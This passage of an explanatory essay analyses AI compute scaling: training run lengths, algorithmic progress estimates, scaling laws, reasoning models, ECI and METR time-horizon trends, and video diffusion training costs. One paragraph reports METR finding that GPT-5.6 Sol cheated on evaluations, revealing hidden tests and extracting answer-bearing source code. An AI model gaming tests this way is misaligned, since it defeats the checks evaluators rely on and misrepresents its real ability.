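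The limit depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year, and if they improved tenfold it would be less than five months. In the formula, a run of half the best length still achieves 82% of the maximum, so a developer loses little by stopping well short and gets its model to customers months earlier. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests the argument against past runs and finds that nearly all versions of the limit are consistent with them, but that the data do not support the underlying account of how researchers choose a run's length. In a reply posted under that piece, a member of Epoch AI defended the argument as an upper bound and accepted that other considerations also affect the choice. It seems right to treat nine months as an upper bound, which developers have little reason to exceed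 and may well stop short of.

Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips. A hundredfold increase would then take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. To keep the old pace, developers would have to increase the computing power of their training clusters fivefold a year, and current construction is slower. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. The combined computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide grows only 2.5-fold a year.

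A company can increase its computing power faster than the world average for a time by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer could also make its final training run larger by spreading it over several sites or by moving chips to it from experiments. Final runs have taken only about a tenth to a quarter of research and development compute spending at the companies with estimates, but moving chips stops working once the final run has most of them. All these options depend on money and electric power remaining available.

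### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much less compute later developers needed to reach it. An early study of image recognition retrained well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. One weakness of this approach, which Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, is that the result depends on how hard the target is. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes progress in methods look small, but it might need an impractical amount to reach a hard one, which makes almost all the improvement seem to come from better methods.

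Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting one formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N (the adjustable weights) and the number of tokens of training text D:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

They then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a model from 2020 could behave like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D.

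The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. From 2014 to 2023, the gain compounded to 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The estimate covers only pre-training and includes any improvement in the quality of the training text. Researchers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. According to one later critique, correcting for this could reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the yearly gain from about 3-fold to 2.4-fold.

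Other methods have produced similar numbers, including the benchmark-based estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users pay for a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Among open models, and with falling hardware prices excluded, the decline was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Ho and colleagues' result and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' result concerns pre-training, the threefold figure concerns the price of running a finished model, and Amodei's is an executive's impression.

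A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute at each date. On this measure, the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

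Several things other than faster invention could produce such a figure. It includes gains from post-training, which were large in those years. Reasoning models also use extra compute at inference, which a count of training compute leaves out. Later developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Most importantly, the figure measures catching up with an earlier model, and a follower can save compute by training on that model's output.

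The dispute matters because gains in methods multiply growth in physical compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold with a threefold annual gain in methods and 80-fold with a 16-fold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true gain may be tenfold or more a year, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic" progress partly results from paying people, or using other models, to produce and select training material.

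The lower range of about three- to fourfold seems safer for estimating when new capabilities will appear, since the MIRI figure applies to followers. But the lower range comes largely from the years before reasoning models, so it could easily be out of date.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could trace less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold total to particular inventions, even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small language models with and without each improvement and compared the compute each version needed. Most changes reduced the compute by less than half. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements overlap.

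They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose value depends on the size of the run. One was the move from the LSTM, the network that dominated language modeling in the mid-2010s, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. In the experiments it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the training compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated that the change to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold.

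The other change concerned how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. A scaling law published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 favored larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the two should grow in equal proportion. This correction hardly matters for small runs, but it reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, bringing the reconstructed total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

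This is an extrapolation from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes would grow large by 10²² FLOP. LSTMs might also have done better with as much tuning as transformers have received. The total still falls 6.5-fold short of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Even so, the experiments give reason to doubt that algorithmic progress is a steady yearly gain available to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware doubling every two years.

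The rate of progress also depends on which old method is the reference. If developers keep training the same current transformer design with compute budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year, its efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year, even though the design never changes. There is no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer. The 63% implies that the compute saving over LSTMs grows roughly as the cube root of training compute, so a run a thousand times larger gets a saving about ten times larger.

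This complicates the definition of effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by a separate gain from methods. If part of the threefold yearly gain exists only because budgets grow, slower spending growth reduces both factors. A forecaster would then predict too much progress during a pause in spending if they set compute growth to zero but kept the threefold gain from methods. The size of the error is unclear for current models because the experiments stop at inventions from 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning.

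### Whether better methods can replace spending

Methods improve so quickly that there is little point in spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run to match a level of capability somebody has already reached. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the cost of reaching a fixed level falls about 4.5-fold a year. A result that took a $400 million run would cost roughly $90 million a year later and $20 million the year after that.

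However, the leading companies can use the same improvements. If two developers adopt a method that triples efficiency and one has ten times the compute of the other, the larger developer still has ten times the effective compute. The extra spending buys it time. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both, the smaller developer takes about ten months to reach the larger one's present position. Spending would lose its importance only if smaller developers had efficiency gains that larger ones lacked.

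Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether AI companies with less compute can keep up with those that have more. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Companies short of compute have a strong motive to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek did develop important methods for doing so. But larger companies employ at least as many talented researchers and can use their rivals' published work. Copying also takes time, because even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own.

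Training on a stronger model's output, often called distillation, helps followers the most. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, the smallest, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 84% on a test of competition mathematics, against 97% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 34% against 72%. A narrow skill is evidently much easier to copy than broad knowledge. The essay's weak guess, based on this and similar cases, is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it. The evidence is thin, as the essay notes, and the individual results give savings in different units.

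Differences in training compute also don't fully explain how models compare. By Epoch AI's estimates, four prominent models released within six weeks in early 2025 differed almost ninetyfold in training compute: 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 probably inefficient for its size. A developer's own methods can therefore offset a large difference in compute at any one time, so ranking models by training compute would be a poor way to rank their ability. The estimates for closed models are rough, and they leave out experiments, which produce much of a developer's know-how.

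The other main reply, based on those experiments, is that finding better methods itself takes compute. Some forecasting models therefore make the rate of discovery depend on the compute used for experiments. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the inventions credited to clever researchers would not have happened, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a company needs large experiments to recognize it.

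The two largest gains give conflicting evidence on this point. The original transformer took only 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which one modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish in about five hours. One estimate is that transformers already needed 20 to 50 times less compute than LSTMs for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The failed attempts before the original transformer must have used more compute, but the decisive test needed little. By contrast, the recipe from the 2020 scaling law was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small, and developers who followed it would have wasted more compute as their models grew.

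## What more compute buys in language models

Developers can calculate fairly well in advance how far extra training compute will lower a language model's prediction error, but it is much harder to know what the model will be able to do. The link between prediction error and ability has weakened further since 2024, because developers have found ways to improve performance that have little to do with prediction error.

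### A tenfold increase in compute

The best-known scaling law comes from the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training text. More compute can lower only these two terms, which together make up the reducible error. The exponents α and β determine how fast the terms shrink, and A and B set their size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at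 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. A developer with ten times as much compute who scales both equally would multiply each by the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
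| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Error from limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Reducible error | 0.247 | 0.175 | 0.124 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by 29%, so halving it takes a hundredfold increase. The total loss falls by less than 4% with the first tenfold increase and less than 3% with the second. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different constants, which put the cut in reducible error at about 34% per tenfold increase. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which gives developers a tenfold increase about every 17 months.

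### Why lower error is hard to translate into ability

A 4% fall in loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Whether anyone notices depends on which tokens account for the improvement. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and others are close to unpredictable, such as a stranger's name. A small number determine whether a proof holds or a program runs. Because the loss averages over all of them, two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in mathematical ability.

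Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time, compared with 37% at 99% per step and 90% at 99.9%. Steady improvement per step can therefore look like no progress for years and then like a sudden new ability. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests, but the loss does not directly measure that skill.

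The forum post *General capability* compares prediction loss to a person's reaction time. Reaction time is somewhat related to mental ability, but nobody would use it to decide whether someone can do a particular job. Similarly, a scaling law gives a developer good grounds to expect that a larger model will be better, but it doesn't predict when any given skill will appear.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

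Until 2024, developers used most of a final run's compute for pre-training, where the Chinchilla formula applies. The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released that September, depend much more on reinforcement learning. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The model writes many attempts, the program grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write longer reasoning, test its intermediate results and go back when something fails, because attempts that do this succeed more often. Since this training rewards correct answers, the model can improve a great deal at mathematics without getting any better at predicting ordinary text.

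This change also makes compute at inference more valuable, since longer reasoning usually gives better answers to hard problems. A developer can also have the model try several times. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 89% of the time, and a program that can recognize the correct answer can then select it. This expense recurs with every question, unlike the expense of training.

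Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores come close to isolating the effect. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and released it less than a month after V3. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, which score 139.0 and 144.8. Both gains of about six points came without a larger pre-training run, but they combine the effects of the new training and the longer answers. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra computing on each answer, better separate out the effect of inference. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 above GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons, so the second difference is suggestive at most.

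Reinforcement learning at first improved models with little additional compute because developers had used so little on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, and that with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a run with 100 units of pre-training and one of post-training, tripling post-training takes two more units, while tripling pre-training takes 200.

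Each tenfold increase in this kind of post-training compute adds more to the total than the last. In the same example, the first raises the whole run from 101 units to 110, the second to 200, and the third to 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could make a tenfold increase every four months. At that pace, the first three would take a year, and the next would require nearly a tenfold increase in compute for the whole run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this growth probably could not last much more than another year.

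### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Under the index's formula, those scores correspond to expected ARC-AGI scores of about 72% for GPT-5 and 17% for GPT-4.5.

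| Model (2025) | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasons before answering | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Optional | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | No | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | No | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Yes | 150.0 |

Among the first four models, the two trained with the least compute scored slightly higher than the two trained with the most, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

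In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

OpenAI did not apply the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would have combined the benefits of both. Epoch AI thinks the company instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model in the time it had. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a larger model, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. It also requires many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors whose models were better at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although it is unclear how much that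 affected the decision.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence about spending than about training compute. According to the same article, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A forecast based only on the final training run would have predicted a worse model, while one based on the whole research budget would have predicted a better one. A larger model may also have written some of GPT-5's training text, and it is debatable whether the compute used for that model should count towards GPT-5's.

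Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute.

### The pace of the ECI

In its dashboard update of November 5, 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual model scores are consistent with that rate and with the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 almost two years later, a rise of 5.8 points a year. Among reasoning models, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of 14.9 points a year.

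The rates of 14 and 6 are not fully comparable because the series for the best non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, after which the leading companies put most of their effort into reasoning models. The lower rate therefore describes 2023 and 2024, and nobody knows how fast non-reasoning models would have improved in 2026 with 2026 budgets.

The timing is also uncertain. In a separate analysis that extends the index back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That is five months before the first reasoning model, but Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are unreliable, and a few of them can easily shift the estimated date. Epoch AI also notes a later acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizons.

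A further test compared how well several trends fit four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a one-time jump between the lines and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that other accelerating curves fit each measure about as well, and that reinforcement learning, reasoning text and heavier use of inference all arrived within a few months. Progress on the fourth measure, built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, did not accelerate.

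There are signs of a second increase in 2026, though mostly from inside the companies. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. METR found that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled since October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the overall speed-up at 1.3- to 3-fold and credited about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

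Three unreleased models contribute to that result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. This would help explain why Epoch AI's public trend is still 14. It also means that outsiders are using an index that may be some months behind the best existing models.

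### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have grown much faster than the ECI seems to, mainly because the two use different scales. ECI scores rise linearly, while time horizons keep doubling. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
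|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting date. It is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, equivalent to yearly growth of 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. Of these estimates, only the one since 2023 has a range, 107 to 161 days. Newsroom America describes the trend as a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year.

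The choice of tasks affects these numbers considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old set and 214 on the new one, while METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the new set lowered the values for old models and raised them for recent ones, the trend became steeper, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

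On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical method that fits the success curves. The correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore somewhat too high, and so is the growth rate since 2024. A 20% cut is small compared with the uncertainty in any one estimate, and it equals about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

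The limited task suite is a more serious problem. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and by early 2026 few remained. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration around that model could be a statistical artifact. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview along with its warning about values above 16 hours.

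In June, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested in the same setup. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Stronger models may be better at finding these shortcuts, which would make cheating a growing problem for any automatically scored test.

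Each doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 or 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The models of 2024 were crossing this easier range, so part of that year's acceleration in time horizons may have little to do with reasoning. By the same argument, the later rise from one hour to several was a larger achievement than the number of doublings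 suggests.

*General capability* raises the possibility that the ECI and the time horizon share a measurement artifact, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems. An artifact seems unlikely to explain gains as large as those DeepSeek got with R1 from the same starting model, but it could affect the estimated rate.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended their measurements to much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America. Progress was less certain on work that is harder to check. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. This pattern is consistent with how reinforcement learning works,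 since the algorithm can reward success only where something can recognize it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of an employee's standard on real tasks at Epoch AI.

### How much of the gain to credit to spending

Capability and training budgets both rose throughout this period, so fitting one to the other can mislead. Since 2024, the cost of frontier runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year and the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year. Dividing one by the other implies that every tenfold rise in cost buys about 26 points, while the rate for non-reasoning models is 11 points. At the current growth in cost, the next tenfold rise will take a little under two years. The two forecasts for the end of that period differ by almost 15 points, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

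The higher figure overstates the effect of spending, because part of the gain came from a new training method. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The ECI of o3 is 21 points above GPT-4's. At 11 points for each tenfold rise in cost, and with chip prices held constant, tripling the compute would account for about five of those points. Even the 11-point figure overstates the effect of spending, because ordinary improvements in methods contributed to it.

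The rest also costs money. Developers paid for the experiments that made reinforcement learning work, and their customers pay for longer answers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus credits much of the recent advance to the tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check the output, rather than to larger models. Those tools cost money to build too, but little of that cost is included in the price of a training run.

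In June 2026, the best public score was still rising at the same rate as in 2025. If cheap post-training had been the whole explanation for progress, progress should have slowed as spending on post-training caught up with spending on pre-training. Larger training runs or AI's own help with research may have kept progress going, but the public data can't show which. Progress would stay tied to budgets if the cause was larger runs, but if it was AI's help with research, training budgets would be a poor guide to the pace of progress, as they already were for GPT-5.

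## What more compute buys in image and video generation

More compute lowers error in image and video models about as reliably as in language models. The resulting benefit to viewers is harder to measure. The largest image and video models appear to have used less compute than the largest language models, though outsiders know very little about the leading models.

### How developers train a diffusion transformer

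Most recent image and video generators are diffusion transformers, which remove noise with the kind of network that language models use. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes the training of one in unusual detail. The model, Movie Gen Video, has 30 billion parameters and makes clips of up to 16 seconds. It treats an image as a video with a single frame, so one network can learn from both.

Before the main training starts, a smaller network called an autoencoder learns to compress a picture into a grid of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. Meta's autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. The system then cuts the grid into 2 × 2 squares, and each square becomes a token. A 256 × 256 pixel picture therefore becomes a 32 × 32 grid and then 256 tokens. Other networks turn the caption into numbers. One processes text letter by letter, and Meta uses it only for words that should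 appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign, because a network that processes whole words has little information about their spelling.

In each training step, the algorithm mixes the compressed picture with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and estimates the difference between the picture and the noise. The loss is the average squared error of this estimate. Suppose one number in the compressed picture is 0.8, the noise at that position is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The network receives −0.1, and the correct answer is 1.2.

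To generate a picture, the system moves every number in the noise slightly in the direction the network estimates, then repeats. With perfect estimates, four steps of 0.3 would move a number from −0.4 to 0.8. Real estimates are rough at first because many pictures fit the same caption, so Movie Gen Video takes 50 steps. This variant of diffusion is called flow matching. When Meta compared it with an older diffusion method on a smaller model, evaluators preferred flow matching by a net 16.5 percentage points (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost).

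Meta trained the model on small images first, then on a mixture of images and video at the same low resolution, and finally on video 768 pixels wide and high. Images take much less compute to process, and collections of captioned images cover more subjects than collections of video. Starting with video gave noticeably worse pictures and motion for the same number of chip-hours. Meta then fine-tuned the model on a small set of clips that people had selected for their lighting, color and movement.

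### Why video is expensive

For video, the autoencoder also compresses time by a factor of eight, so a 16-second clip at 16 frames a second goes from 256 frames to 32. At the higher resolution, each of these takes 48 × 48 tokens, and the whole clip takes 73,728. A 500-word page of text is about 670 tokens, so the clip has as many tokens as about 110 pages, or about seven pages per second of video.

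Compute grows faster than the number of tokens, because a transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with every other. The compute for attention therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens. With the model dimensions Meta published, each token of a full clip needs about 60 billion operations to pass through the model's weights and another 87 billion for attention. In a 256-pixel image, attention adds less than 1%. Language models can skip about half of the attention work because each token depends only on the tokens before it, while a video model compares every frame with both earlier and later ones.

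| Training stage | Images or clips processed | Tokens in each, at most | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 3% |
| Video and images, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 21% |
| Video and images, 768 pixels | 74 million | 73,728 | 76% |

The shares in the last column are estimated by treating every sample in the two video stages as a full-length clip, although many were shorter. Meta confirms that most of the compute went to the 768-pixel stage. Language model developers usually do the reverse, training on shorter passages for most of the run.

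By the same calculation, doubling the clip to 32 seconds would multiply the computation for one pass through the network by 3.2, and doubling its height and width instead would multiply it by 11. Meta avoided the second increase by generating video at 768 pixels and using a separate 7-billion-parameter model to enlarge it to full high definition.

These figures also give a rough cost for generating video. Each of the 50 steps normally takes two passes, one with the caption and one without it, and the difference between them is used to strengthen the caption's influence. A full clip needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take 45 minutes on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.50, or about 9 cents per second of video. A single 768-pixel image would cost about 2 cents. Meta designed its 50 steps to imitate a 250-step schedule, which would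 have cost five times as much. These amounts cover chip rental for a 2024 model without the enlargement step, and a commercial price would also include other costs and profit.

### Training budgets

Epoch AI estimates that Movie Gen Video took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which matches the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens for the roughly 9.2 trillion tokens in the table above. The rule ignores attention, which could raise the total to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if all the clips were full length. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one million H100-hours of training, which would cost about $2 million to rent, while the FLOP estimates imply a rental cost of $4 million to $8 million. Meta used up to 6,144 H100s at once, and buying that many at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each would cost $184 million. The training would have occupied the full cluster for only a week or two.

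The table below converts other estimates into rental costs. It uses the middle of the price and utilization ranges given earlier, which puts the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at $26 million.

| Model | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | below 10²³ | below $0.3 million |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | not given | $0.2 million (developer's claim) |
| Movie Gen Video | Images and video | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
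| Sora Turbo | Video | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | $3 million to $260 million |
| GPT-4o | Mainly text | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | $26 million to $130 million |

Epoch AI's 80% range for the cost of Sora Turbo, an early commercial version of OpenAI's video generator, spans a factor of 100, compared with a factor of five for GPT-4o. Sora Turbo could therefore have cost a small fraction of what GPT-4o did or several times more.

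On another page, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as models that probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels all three estimates speculative. Its reasons are that they produced better video than Movie Gen and that their developers had plenty of computing power. This is weak evidence. The page puts Movie Gen's compute slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table gives less than a fifth of that. If the table is right, a model would have needed about six times Movie Gen's compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could have produced better video with less. In Meta's own tests, evaluators slightly preferred Movie Gen to the clips OpenAI had published from the first Sora, although later preference tests favored Sora.

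*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reports that its video model cost $200,000 to train and matched HunyuanVideo and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha in human evaluations and on VBench, an automatic test. Five months earlier, however, Meta's evaluators had preferred Movie Gen to Gen-3 Alpha by a net 35 points. As with DeepSeek-V3, the low figure is the cost of catching up, in this case to a target some way behind the leaders.

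Large budgets seem to matter even less for images. Epoch AI found no image model it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In mid-2025, Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the image leaderboards, although its developer probably lacked the resources for a training run that large.

According to Epoch AI, the largest language and vision models used similar amounts of training compute until 2020. In late 2019, Google's language model T5-11B took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP and its image-recognition model Noisy Student took 2.6 × 10²². By early 2023, GPT-4 had used about 110 times as much compute as ViT-22B, a large image-recognition model from Google. Video models narrowed the gap somewhat. Meta's language model Llama 3.1-405B used 24 times as much compute as Movie Gen, the video model Meta released less than three months later.

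Standalone vision models never caught up with language models in training compute, because developers began building image understanding into large general models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Comparing the two therefore understates how much compute now goes into models that work with images. Still, no publicly documented image or video generator has yet matched the largest language models in training compute.

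### Scaling laws for images and video

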